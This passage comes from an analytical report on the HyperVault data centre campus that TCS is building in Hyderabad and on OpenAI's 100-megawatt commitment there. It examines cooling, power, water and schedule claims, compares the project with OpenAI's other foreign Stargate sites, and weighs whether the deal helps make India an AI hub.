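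HyperVault's "direct-to-chip" liquid cooling will cool only the hottest components, and fans will have to cool the rest. Nanda expected liquid to do about 70% of the cooling and air 30%. If that split holds inside a 170-kilowatt rack, air will have to remove about 50 kilowatts of heat, five times what an ordinary rack produces. The halls will therefore need powerful air cooling as well as liquid cooling, which helps explain why Nanda put the cost of a data centre cooled only by air lower, at about ₹35 crore per megawatt.

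The extra expense saves electricity. Engineers measure a site's energy efficiency by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power the whole site draws divided by the power its computers use. Nanda gave a PUE of 1.45 to 1.6 for existing Indian data centres and a target of 1.25 to 1.3 for HyperVault. A 100-megawatt site with a PUE of 1.3 can run 77 megawatts of computers, or about 450 racks at 170 kilowatts each. With a PUE of 1.5, it could run only 67 megawatts.

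Nanda told reporters that these racks would be "on a par or even ahead of anything" built elsewhere. They could plausibly be on a par, since they would use more power than Nvidia's standard 2025 rack. But in 2025 Nvidia also announced a design for racks of about 600 kilowatts, far above the 370 kilowatts that Nanda gave as HyperVault's upper limit. By the time the campus opens, its buildings may not suit the densest racks on the market.

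### Steady power and "green energy"

Nanda told investors that grid connections were much easier to get in India, and HyperVault doesn't plan to depend on on-site gas turbines, as some American sites do while they wait for the grid. He described a design with lines from two substations, so that a fault at one would not cut off the site, along with large batteries and "captive" power. In India, captive power can come from generators on the site or from a share in a wind or solar farm elsewhere. Nanda did not specify which HyperVault would use.

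Batteries can take over immediately when a power line fails, but they run down, so a long outage would still require a second line or a generator. HyperVault is aiming slightly above "Tier 3", an industry standard under which engineers can service any part of the power or cooling system without turning off the computers.

TCS has promised "green energy" without defining the term. The weakest version would require HyperVault only to buy as much renewable electricity over a year as the campus uses. It could then buy surplus solar power at midday and run on ordinary grid power at night, much of it from coal. A stricter version would require it to match renewable supply to the campus's use in every hour.

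A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. If solar panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average, 400 megawatts of panels would generate that much over the year. But the site would also need about 1,400 megawatt-hours of storage to get through 14 hours without useful sun, and still more for cloudy days in the monsoon. The full gigawatt would need ten times as much solar capacity and storage. Adding wind farms, which can generate at night, would reduce the storage needed.

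Nanda seemed to have the stricter version in mind, since he told investors that green power would cost less than grid power "even on a round-the-clock basis". TCS hoped to keep some of the difference as profit. Saluja doubted this because large tenants in India usually pay the actual cost of electricity, and distributors charge for carrying it from distant wind and solar farms. Nanda replied that the total cost would still be lower, but called his answer only "directional". TPG also has a reason to want low-carbon power because, according to Outsourcing Digest, it is investing partly through its climate fund. TCS has not named a supplier or promised to match the campus's electricity use with green power hour by hour.

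### The "water-neutral" claim

TCS wrote that the campus would use "water-neutral design principles", which is weaker than a promise to be water-neutral. "Water-neutral" has no single legal meaning, but companies usually use it to mean that they return as much water to an area as they consume there, for example by treating sewage or collecting rain.

The water in the pipes that cool the chips goes round in a closed loop, so it needs little topping up. Most water use comes from the equipment that releases the heat outdoors. Cooling towers do this by evaporating water, and each litre carries away about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. If a 100-megawatt site released all its heat this way, the amount evaporated would be:

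2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day ÷ 0.68 = about 3.5 million litres a day

India's planning standard for city water supply is 135 litres per person a day, so this much water would supply about 26,000 people. At 1 gigawatt, the site would use enough for 260,000. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, use almost no water but need more electricity in hot weather. TCS has not disclosed which kind of cooling it will install, though that choice matters more to water use than the "neutral" label.

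Stan contrasts the claim with European Union law, which requires any data centre above 500 kilowatts to report its total water use and drinking water use every year. The Hyderabad campus could be 2,000 times that size, but Stan writes that nobody in India has to prove the claim. European operators don't have to prove that they are water-neutral either, but others can check such a claim against the figures they report.

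India has more general rules. Its securities regulator, SEBI, requires the 1,000 largest listed companies, including TCS, to publish their water withdrawal and consumption each year. Companies report a company-wide total and can choose whether to include subsidiaries such as HyperVault. Large building projects also need environmental clearance under the Environmental Impact Assessment Notification of 2006. Developers have to estimate their water needs when they apply, then report every six months on whether they are meeting the clearance conditions.

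These rules could produce useful figures for Hyderabad, but they don't test whether a site is water-neutral. Stan is therefore right about the water-neutrality claim, but it would be wrong to conclude that Indian companies have no duty to report water use. For now, water neutrality is only a design aim. For others to check it, TCS would have to publish the campus's annual water use, where the water comes from, and how much it returns to the same area.

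### What HyperVault still has to do

As of early December 2026, TCS does not appear to have announced the start of construction or a customer for the campus. Some of the remaining steps can overlap.

| Step | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Land | HyperVault has secured 264 acres |
| Permits, including environmental clearance | None announced |
| Tenant | OpenAI has committed to 100 MW, location not given |
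| Money | Up to ₹18,000 crore from TCS and TPG, no loan announced |
| Power and water | Two grid connections planned, no suppliers named |
| Construction | No start announced, 18 months planned |
| Chips and network | No buyer or supplier named |
| Installation and testing | Can finish only after the building has power and cooling |

The only opening date, a target of 2 June 2028, comes from *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad* (Hart, 2026). TCS's release gave no date. Telangana became a state on 2 June 2014, so the target may have come from politicians who wanted to open the campus on the anniversary. The article also converts ₹70,000 crore to $8.2 billion, about a tenth more than Reuters does, which is a reason to be careful with its other details.

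On Nanda's 18-month schedule, HyperVault would have to begin building by early December 2026 to finish by June 2028, which is possible but tight. The tenant might then need more time to install and test its chips. Seksaria's earlier forecast of first revenue around the 2027–28 financial year, which ends in March 2028, now looks harder to meet. Without a confirmed start to construction, June 2028 is not a reliable date for OpenAI's first computing power in India.

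## How the Indian agreement compares with OpenAI's other foreign sites in December 2026

HyperVault has not finished a building for OpenAI, and as far as public announcements show, no other foreign Stargate partner has either. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi are closest to opening. The Korean project is on hold, the British one is paused, and the Argentine one had not started by the spring. OpenAI's main new foreign arrangement since February is a contract for computing power in Malaysia, which Firmus and OpenAI announced without using the Stargate name.

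### The United Arab Emirates

G42 began building Stargate UAE in 2025. The partners still expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, published in late October. Neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced an opening by early December, which leaves them less than four weeks to meet the target. By mid-2026, OpenAI offered to process customers' requests in the UAE, so it must have had access to GPUs there, though not necessarily at the Stargate site.

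The war in Iran, which began in February, has made the Stargate UAE site more dangerous. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) describes Iranian attacks in March that damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its supposed location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

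Six people told Reuters that the Emirati authorities were revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus around Stargate UAE. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. The authorities were also considering underground buildings, missile and drone interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power. Sensitive data, such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains. Builders would probably complete the first gigawatt at the current site, with some added protection, so the change would mainly affect the other four gigawatts.

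Reuters could not establish how this would affect costs or dates. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress". Independent evidence partly supports these accounts. State-backed companies kept building through the war after taking steps to protect their workers, according to people quoted in the Saudi business press (الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026)).

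Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion for 1 gigawatt. This is about what Epoch AI estimates for a complete American site, so the figure probably includes the chips. At the same rate, the first 200 megawatts would cost $6 billion. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. If that refers to all 5 gigawatts, national demand is about 20 gigawatts and the first 200 megawatts would add 1%.

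OpenAI also has customers in the UAE. On 2 November it signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, which 刘 (2026), in *从韩国三星、SK到阿布扎比，奥尔特曼亚洲行释放什么信号？*, describes in some detail:

- The state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's models in its operations and investment decisions, running them on infrastructure inside the UAE.
- The Abu Dhabi government will use AI to check applications for permits and certificates against its regulations. A pilot for food imports is already running, and officials still make the final decisions.
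- Mubadala, a sovereign investment fund, will use the models to analyse investments.
- Inception42, a G42 company, will spend five years helping OpenAI sell to local government, businesses and schools.

The parties published no prices or minimum purchases, so these agreements don't show how much computing power the UAE will need. OpenAI may also want money from Abu Dhabi. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI therefore has reasons to support the Abu Dhabi project even if the war makes it slower and more expensive. Tata also builds for OpenAI and buys from it, but has announced no investment in the company.

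### South Korea

Construction of the two Korean data centres was due to begin in March 2026, but SK Telecom told Reuters in February that the start date was still under review (Reuters' *Minister* (2026)). By September the project was on hold because the companies could not find a site with enough power and water, according to unnamed sources cited in ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026). SK said there had been no progress since it signed the letter of intent in October 2025.

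OpenAI gave a different explanation. Kim Kyung-hoon, who runs its Korean business, told reporters on 9 September that because AI was developing so fast, OpenAI now needed a somewhat different kind of data centre than it had imagined a year earlier. Kim said adjusting the plans was taking longer than expected, but talks were continuing (안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'*).

Both explanations could be true. The original plan was for 20 megawatts at each site, about what 20,000 American homes use. An industrial country should be able to supply that in most places. If OpenAI now wants larger buildings or racks that use more power, the original locations might not have enough electricity or cooling water. OpenAI has not announced a new size, so this is a guess.

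The Korean government may have made the search harder. It had persuaded OpenAI to follow its regional policy and build far from Seoul, but in February a science ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that there was "no concrete administrative support yet" for the construction.

OpenAI may also serve Korean customers by renting capacity from an existing provider, much as it chose to do through Microsoft in Norway, and leave the joint ventures for later. Kim said the company was talking to several local infrastructure companies about processing requests inside the country, and hoped that its models would one day run on Korean clouds.

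Memory chips are more urgent for OpenAI in Korea. When Altman visited at the end of October, Samsung had already sold its 2027 supply of high-bandwidth memory, and SK hynix had firm contracts or was in negotiations for its production through 2029. Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, adds that the 900,000 wafers a month in the 2025 agreements were a production target, not a binding order. The research firm TrendForce expects the average price of this memory to rise 121% in 2027, partly because customers are moving to more expensive types.

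刘 writes that Stargate staff had reportedly met Korean companies several times before the visit to discuss contract sizes, memory supply and other terms. The two Korean sites were probably not the priority in those talks, because OpenAI needs memory for all its data centres and the sites would add only 40 megawatts to the roughly 18 gigawatts under contract in the United States.

### Argentina, Germany and Australia

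In April 2026, w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* described Argentina's project as "yet to take off". The article places the project in Patagonia and calls the deal between the government, OpenAI and Sur Energy a landmark agreement, although OpenAI had described only a letter of intent. A project at that stage can stay idle for a long time without anyone formally cancelling it.

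OpenAI for Germany was due to launch in 2026, and it is unclear whether civil servants can use it yet. Its success would be weak evidence about data centres built for OpenAI, because SAP planned to provide the 4,000 GPUs and OpenAI only the models. The GPUs would need about 9 megawatts at the power use per GPU planned for Loughton.

In Australia, NEXTDC expects to deliver the first phase in Sydney in the second half of 2027. The project is on schedule, but the last known agreement with OpenAI is the memorandum of December 2025, which did not oblige OpenAI to take any capacity. OpenAI's next announced deal with an Australian company was for data centres in Malaysia.

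### The Firmus contract in Malaysia

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI and Firmus, a Sydney-based neocloud whose investors include Nvidia, announced a "multi-year strategic partnership" for dedicated computing capacity at two Malaysian sites. Firmus will install Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, with 72 GPUs per rack, and use cooling and electrical modules built in New South Wales (Firmus, 2026). OpenAI will be "an anchor customer". In Malaysia it is renting computing capacity with the chips included, whereas in India it appears to be renting a building that still needs chips.

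The companies did not say how much capacity OpenAI would get. Firmus wrote that the partnership brought its contracted total to more than 900 megawatts, but that total covers all its customers at seven sites in Australia, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia. An even split would give the two Malaysian sites about 260 megawatts between them, but nothing suggests that Firmus divided the capacity evenly or that OpenAI would take all of it at both sites.

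Firmus's wording leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI had signed the deal. Firmus wrote that OpenAI "will contract" the capacity, which suggests signing was still to come, but it also included the partnership in its contracted total. The total is stronger evidence and suggests a firm commitment, because a company preparing to sell shares would take a serious risk by counting capacity that nobody had agreed to buy. However, Firmus also had a reason to announce as large a number as possible.

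On 9 October Firmus shelved a $5 billion share listing, which would have been the second-largest in Australian history, and turned to private investors. The company blamed market conditions, while *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* (Murdoch and Chen, 2026) reported lukewarm demand for the shares. In November *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026), a post on an investment blog, said the need for cash to buy chips was holding the company back.

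A rough calculation shows why. At $2 billion to $3 billion for every 100 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's American prices, computing hardware for 900 megawatts would cost:

9 × $2 billion to $3 billion = $18 billion to $27 billion

Some of this hardware is already running at Firmus's sites in Australia and Singapore. Even a successful listing would have paid for less than a third of the total, so Firmus would still have had to borrow heavily or find customers willing to pay in advance.

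Neither Malaysian data centre is ready. eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* describes them as "planned", and Firmus wants all five of its unfinished sites in service by September 2028. HyperVault could open around the same time if it meets the June 2028 date reported for Hyderabad. The builder in Malaysia may not be able to afford the chips it must pay for, while the builder in India can afford its part of the project, but nobody has said who will buy the chips there.

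OpenAI also wants the sites for different purposes. Katti, who then led its computing strategy, said the Malaysian sites would serve users "across the region and around the world". They could therefore handle many of the ordinary requests from Indian users. If they do, any expansion in India beyond 100 megawatts would depend mainly on customers whose data must stay in the country.

### The nine countries compared

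The table counts capacity as firm only if OpenAI has reportedly committed to it or a builder is already constructing it for Stargate. The power figures for Britain and Germany are estimates based on their GPU counts.

| Country | Firm capacity | Capacity hoped for | Builder and owner | OpenAI's role | Main purpose | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 100 MW, contract terms undisclosed | 1 GW | HyperVault, chip owner undisclosed | First tenant | Work for Indian government and business | Land secured in Hyderabad, OpenAI's site not confirmed |
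| UAE | 200 MW under construction, OpenAI's obligation undisclosed | 1 GW | G42 builds, chip owner undisclosed | Operator, with Oracle | Users in the UAE and nearby countries | First phase due by year's end, no opening announced |
| Malaysia | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Firmus | Anchor customer | Users in Asia and elsewhere | In development, due by September 2028 |
| Norway | None directly, share through Microsoft undisclosed | 230 MW, perhaps 520 MW, in the original plan | Nscale | Customer of Microsoft | European AI under European rules | Under construction for Microsoft |
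| Britain | None announced | Up to 31,000 GPUs, about 67 MW | Nscale | Possible customer | Work that must stay in Britain | Paused |
| Germany | None for OpenAI's own use | 4,000 GPUs, about 9 MW | SAP | Supplier of models | Public services and research | Launch due in 2026, not confirmed |
| South Korea | None announced | 40 MW | Planned joint ventures with Samsung SDS and SK Telecom | Part-owner and user | Users undisclosed | On hold in September, talks continuing |
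| Argentina | None announced | Up to 500 MW | Sur Energy, partners undisclosed | Possible customer | Users undisclosed | Not started by April |
| Australia | None announced | 550 or 650 MW for the whole campus | NEXTDC | Intended first customer | Sensitive government, business and research work | Planned, first phase due in late 2027 |

Stargate has 300 megawatts of firm foreign capacity with a published size, all of it in India and the UAE. That is less than 2% of what OpenAI has under contract in the United States. The capacity in Malaysia would raise the share, but only to about 7% even if it included all of Firmus's 900 megawatts.

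### Is India one of OpenAI's largest foreign commitments?

Some press reports have called the Indian agreement one of OpenAI's largest commitments outside the United States. Whether this is right depends partly on which capacity one counts.

| Position | By firm first phase | By full planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UAE, 200 MW | India and UAE, 1 GW each |
| 2 | India, 100 MW | |
| 3 | No other published figure | Australia, 550 or 650 MW |
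| 4 | | Norway, 520 MW |
| 5 | | Argentina, up to 500 MW |
| 6 | | Britain, about 67 MW |
| 7 | | South Korea, 40 MW |
| 8 | | Germany, about 9 MW |
| Unknown | Malaysia, Norway through Microsoft | Malaysia |

India ranks second to the UAE by capacity firmly committed in the first phase. It could rank lower, because OpenAI may have contracted more than 100 megawatts in Malaysia, which would take only about a ninth of Firmus's total. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's Norwegian capacity could also be larger than India's first phase, although OpenAI originally discussed only about 115 megawatts there.

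India could also be first if "commitment" means something OpenAI must honour. TCS told investors that the 100 megawatts were committed. In the UAE, the only agreement whose legal form is public is a memorandum of understanding, and G42's construction work doesn't show what OpenAI must pay. OpenAI may well have signed a binding contract there since, but it has not published one.

India ties with the UAE for first place by full planned capacity. This ranking is much less useful, because it includes 900 megawatts that OpenAI may never take and counts a paused project the same as one under construction. It also depends on how much of the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is counted. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. Counting all of it puts the UAE far ahead,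 though most of the campus has no known connection with OpenAI.

Abu Dhabi is also the larger of the two firm projects by cost. Its first 200 megawatts would cost about $6 billion at the full gigawatt's cost per megawatt, while OpenAI's first 100 megawatts in India would cost $3.0 billion to $3.7 billion, including chips. OpenAI's own commitment in India could be far smaller if it pays only rent.

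All these rankings leave out the capacity that OpenAI rents abroad at sites that don't carry its name. When it gave up its direct plan in Norway, a spokesperson said it would use Microsoft there "just as we already do in other parts of the world", according to w.media. OpenAI has not said how much of its $250 billion commitment to Azure will pay for computing power abroad, but even 2% would be $5 billion, more than the cost of the first phase in India.

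The claim is reasonable if it covers only named sites with a published size, but it makes the Indian agreement sound bigger than it is. At 100 megawatts, a tenth of a gigawatt, India ranks high mainly because OpenAI has made so few firm commitments abroad.

### What separates progress from delay

Of the nine projects, those in the UAE, India and Malaysia seem to be advancing. The projects in Britain, South Korea and Argentina have stalled, and OpenAI has dropped its direct plan in Norway. The other two are harder to classify because the German project is mainly a software service and the Australian one isn't due until 2027.

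OpenAI had no known binding contract in any of the four countries where its plans stalled, while in India and Malaysia the builders have described the capacity as committed or contracted. Contracts may have helped those projects proceed, but the pattern probably also reflects companies signing once they have solved most of the problems. The UAE is an exception, because G42 started building there with only a memorandum in place.

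A contract also doesn't guarantee completion. Anthropic may be able to cancel a $45 billion agreement with Nscale if Nscale fails to finance a data centre in West Virginia or delivers it late, according to a Financial Times report cited in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). India does well on this factor, but it is not known on what terms OpenAI could leave HyperVault.

OpenAI blamed expensive power when it paused its British project, but it also gave up its direct plan at Narvik, where power is cheap. In South Korea, the reported problem was finding a suitable site with enough power and water at any price. Availability may therefore matter more than price, at least for customers who need their data in a particular country. India looks promising on both price and availability, but HyperVault has not named a power supplier.

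The sites also differ in how well funded their builders are. G42 had enough backing to keep building during a war. Nscale, with support from Aker and a contract from Microsoft, kept building in Norway without OpenAI. Sur Energy had little public record and no complete consortium. Firmus is harder to classify because it has customers but is short of cash, and investors have become more cautious about such companies. 정 reports that the cloud company CoreWeave lost 23.6% of its market value in one week in October, and that some executives expect the number of neoclouds to fall from hundreds to between seven and ten.

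The Indian site is one of the stronger of OpenAI's foreign projects because TCS and TPG back HyperVault. However, a shortage of money for chips could still delay OpenAI even if the building is ready on time.

**Local demand.** The UAE has state companies and government departments that have agreed to use OpenAI's models locally. India has a very large number of ChatGPT users, but most of them don't need a data centre in the country, and OpenAI has not published how many paying customers do. Britain also has banks and public bodies that want local processing, but OpenAI still paused Stargate UK. After the pause, OpenAI said "we continue to explore Stargate UK", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), which suggests that it still saw some demand. A site can also attract OpenAI without much local demand if it can serve users elsewhere, as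 in Malaysia.

Governments supported the projects in Argentina and South Korea with announcements, and neither project has started. In the UAE, the national security adviser controls the builder, state-owned companies are customers, and the US government supports the campus through an agreement with Abu Dhabi. It seems to matter whether a government provides money, land or customers. India falls between these cases because Telangana competed to attract HyperVault, but no government has promised to pay for OpenAI's capacity or use a fixed amount of it.

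None of the five factors perfectly separates the advancing projects from the stalled ones, and with so few cases even a perfect match would prove little. Without Germany and Australia, three of the remaining seven countries have advancing projects, and there are 35 ways to choose three countries from seven. A factor that had no influence but was present in three countries would therefore have a 1 in 35 chance of matching exactly the three that are advancing. With five such independent factors, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 13%.

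The classification could also change quickly. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in its seventh month, and the Malaysian contract is only in its third. The Indian agreement is almost ten months old, but HyperVault has not yet reached the stage at which a delayed building might give OpenAI a reason to leave.

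## Whether the agreement helps make India an AI hub

Tata Group wrote in its February release that the HyperVault capacity would "position India as a global AI hub", but it did not define a hub. The term could mean a place where companies put large amounts of AI computing, whoever uses it, a large market for AI products, or a country that produces its own AI models and companies. The most demanding meaning is a country that controls the AI it depends on, so that no foreign company or government can withdraw it. A country can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Norway, for example, has cheap power and a growing AI site at Narvik, but the site's main customer is Microsoft.

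### How much computing 100 megawatts adds

India's installed data centre capacity grew from about 375 megawatts in 2020 to 1.57 gigawatts in August 2026, according to an official factsheet summarised in IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). OpenAI's first phase would add about 6% to that. India's capacity is low by world standards, only about a third more than that of Stargate's Abilene campus.

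The agreement looks larger when compared with recent demand. The property consultancy JLL found that tenants in India took up 101 megawatts in the first half of 2026, so OpenAI's 100-megawatt contract equals about half a year of national demand. Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026), which reports JLL's findings, gives a record low vacancy rate of 2.8%. That is about 45 megawatts, so OpenAI could not have rented 100 megawatts of empty space even if the buildings had suited AI chips.

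The first phase would also more than double the 30 to 60 megawatts of AI load that Nanda's 2025 estimate implied for the whole country. But HyperVault has not announced the start of construction, and other AI sites will probably open first. Large projects are also becoming more common. The consultancy Knight Frank counted 27 planned facilities above 100 megawatts in seven Indian markets, up from 15 a year earlier, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre pipeline shifts towards larger facilities* (2026).

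Forecasts for the end of the decade are much higher than today's capacity:

| Forecaster | Capacity | By |
|---|---|---|
| Government factsheet | Nearly 8 GW | 2030 |
| Crisil, a rating agency | About 7.5 GW | March 2030 |
| Rubix Data Sciences | 6.5 GW | 2030 |
| JLL | 6 GW | 2029 |

If India's total capacity reached 8 gigawatts, OpenAI's 100 megawatts would be little more than 1% of it, and the full gigawatt would be an eighth. But these forecasts may be too high. The consultancy CBRE expected developers to add about 330 megawatts in 2026, bringing the total to 2 gigawatts, according to Prokerala's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2* (2026). To reach Crisil's figure, developers would then have to add about 1.7 gigawatts a year, five times what CBRE expected for 2026.

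The investment totals are even harder to compare. IANS's *India’s data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026) gives Crisil's estimate of more than ₹3 lakh crore (₹3 trillion, or about $32 billion) for roughly 6 gigawatts of new capacity. JLL expects $110 billion for 4.4 gigawatts. That is about $5 billion per gigawatt for Crisil and $25 billion for JLL. Crisil's rate is close to TCS's estimate for buildings without chips, while JLL's is high enough to include a lot of computing hardware.

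### The rival projects

The official factsheet separates about $70 billion of investment already under way from a further $90 billion that companies have only announced. Google's project at Visakhapatnam, a port in Andhra Pradesh, is in the first group. AFP reported in October that excavators were clearing forest and farmland for the 600-acre site, part of a $15 billion investment (The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026)). It will be Google's largest data centre outside the United States. The state's chief minister, N Chandrababu Naidu, has promised to open it on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day (Aruna's *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (2026)). Like the date reported for Hyderabad, this one may have been chosen partly for political reasons.

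Reliance, which had earlier discussed hosting OpenAI's models at Jamnagar, is going ahead there without OpenAI. In June, Akash Ambani told shareholders that the first 120 megawatts should start running by the end of 2026 (Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026)). To open that soon, the site must already have been under construction.

The same month, Reliance agreed to build a 168-megawatt data centre at Jamnagar for Meta. The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026) describes terms much like OpenAI's, with an Indian builder, an American tenant and "an option to scale". Unlike OpenAI and TCS, Reliance and Meta named the site and promised delivery within two years.

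| Project | Announced size | Main user | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Visakhapatnam | "Gigawatt-scale" | Google | Under construction, due in 2028 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 120 MW first phase | Reliance's AI business | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Reliance for Meta, Jamnagar | 168 MW, may grow | Meta | Agreement signed, due by mid-2028 |
| HyperVault, Hyderabad | Up to 1 GW | Not named, possibly OpenAI | Land secured, no start announced |

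Rubix names Microsoft, Amazon and Google as the companies behind a $90 billion pipeline, but Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity likely to quadruple to 6.5 GW by 2030* (2026) gives no separate figure for any of them. JLL expects the largest cloud companies to build 1.4 gigawatts for themselves by 2029, with Hyderabad and Visakhapatnam as the main new locations. HCLTech, a competitor of TCS, also plans a data centre with Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up that develops its own language models.

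These projects weaken the best argument for OpenAI's importance to India, that an anchor customer makes it possible to fund a new industry. The argument holds for HyperVault, which needed a tenant before it could build. Lenders might find a second building easier to finance once the first was full and earning rent. But Google doesn't need a tenant, and Reliance found one in Meta. India would probably get large AI data centres without OpenAI, though perhaps not from TCS.

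### Would the computing serve the world or India?

India's 2026–27 budget exempts foreign companies from tax until 2047 on cloud services they sell to global clients from data centres in India, as CRN Asia's *India’s data centre capacity crosses 1.5 GW as metro hubs drive growth* explains. The government gives up this tax in the hope that Indian landlords, builders and power companies will earn more.

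Chandrasekaran made a similar case to TCS's shareholders in May. Rediff reports the argument that global constraints are making India a strategic destination for AI infrastructure. The argument has some merit, since developers in Britain and South Korea have had trouble getting power.

Meta's building fits the idea of India as an AI hub well, because it will serve the company's operations worldwide. OpenAI's first phase fits less well, because OpenAI wants it mainly for customers in India. OpenAI later chose Malaysia for capacity that would serve users in many countries. The tax exemption could still matter if OpenAI decides to expand in India, since serving foreign users from there would give it a reason to take far more than 100 megawatts. It is unclear how the tax authorities would classify a ChatGPT subscription.

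India is already an AI hub in the sense of being a large market. More than 100 million Indians were using ChatGPT every week before the agreement, without an OpenAI data centre in the country. The lower latency of a local data centre would change little for most of them.

The agreement could attract more customers that handle sensitive data. CRN Asia notes that the Reserve Bank of India requires companies to store all payment data in the country. OpenAI can already store such data in India, so this rule alone doesn't require local GPUs. But a bank may want its documents processed there too, even where the law doesn't require it. The Tata Group also brings its own employees and TCS's clients.

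Government work is a less certain source of demand. The National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, already runs national data centres in four cities and 37 smaller ones in state capitals, according to the factsheet. OpenAI would have to persuade ministries to use a private data centre and a foreign model for work they can keep on government premises. Some may well agree, because the government's data centres don't give them access to OpenAI's newest models.

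### Indian models and companies

The agreement does least to make India a source of AI models. OpenAI will develop its models elsewhere and run them in India. TCS will learn how to operate densely packed, liquid-cooled data centres and how to install OpenAI's products for clients. These skills will help TCS lease out data centres and serve clients, but they won't make it a developer of models.

The government's IndiaAI Mission is aimed more directly at making India an AI hub. Under its computing scheme, 14 private providers make 38,231 GPUs available for AI development at a subsidised ₹65 an hour, or about 70 US cents (Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*). OpenAI's first 100 megawatts would hold roughly 33,000 to 43,000 GPUs. OpenAI would therefore have about as many GPUs for its own use as the government has gathered for India's researchers and start-ups,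 and OpenAI's would probably be newer.

India does not necessarily need a 100-megawatt building to train a good model. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Motif, a South Korean start-up with fewer than 30 people. Motif had 768 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which used less than 2 megawatts, and spent about $15 million on computing to train Motif 3, including experiments. Kan and colleagues rate Motif 3 as the best model from outside China that anyone can download.

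IndiaAI has about 50 times as many GPUs as Motif had. Some are older, and many users have to share them, but the scheme should still have enough computing for a project the size of Motif's. A shortage of experienced researchers or good data in Indian languages may be a bigger obstacle. Matching the largest American models would be harder, because their developers use far more computing than Motif did.

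The agreement also provides for professional certifications and training for young Indians, which could help companies use AI. Supporters can argue that skills matter more than buildings. But the training does not depend on the data centre, and learning to use ChatGPT at work does not prepare people to build a competitor.

### Jobs

Data centres create few permanent jobs for the money they cost. The Pioneer reports that the Telangana government and TCS expect the whole Hyderabad campus to create about 7,000 direct and indirect jobs. The investment is up to ₹70,000 crore, or up to ₹10 crore (about $1 million) per job. If jobs were proportional to capacity, OpenAI's 100 megawatts would account for about 700 of them. In 2025 TCS cut about 2% of its staff, or around 12,000 people, which is more than the whole campus is expected to employ.

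Other projects create fewer jobs for their cost. In August, Andhra Pradesh approved a ₹31,387-crore AI data centre that should employ up to 1,000 people (Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026)). That is about $3.3 million per job. The difference may only reflect what each government counted, because "indirect" jobs can include those at suppliers, shops and restaurants.

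Google has tried to answer this objection at Visakhapatnam, where residents fear they will get too few jobs in return for the damage. Alexander Smith, the company's head of infrastructure and energy for Asia-Pacific, told AFP that an average Google development employs about 4,200 construction workers a year for three to five years and then "hundreds" of specialists. He also said Google supports nine jobs in the surrounding community for every job inside a data centre (Gulf News' *Why Google's massive $15b AI data centre in India has sparked protests* (2026)). If the same ratio held in Hyderabad, about 700 of the 7,000 people would work at the campus.

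The construction jobs are real but temporary. The ninefold figure is Google's own average across its sites, and it may not apply to an Indian district where local people lack the specialist skills. On employment alone, the critics have the better case. A government that mainly wanted jobs would probably do better to give its land and electricity to another industry.

### Power, water and public money

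The Central Electricity Authority, part of India's power ministry, forecasts that data centres could need 17 gigawatts by 2031–32, more than double the capacity the factsheet projects for 2030. The research firm BloombergNEF expects a slower rise, from 11 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 to 91 in 2035, an average draw of about 10 gigawatts. OpenAI's 100 megawatts of capacity would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year at full load, or 8% of what all Indian data centres used in 2025.

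Generating the electricity may be easier than delivering it. Energetica India's *India's data centre capacity quadruples* reports BloombergNEF's warning that slow construction of transmission lines has already delayed some power projects in India and could also delay large data centres. If a data centre does not cover the full cost of new lines and power plants, other electricity customers may have to pay the rest.

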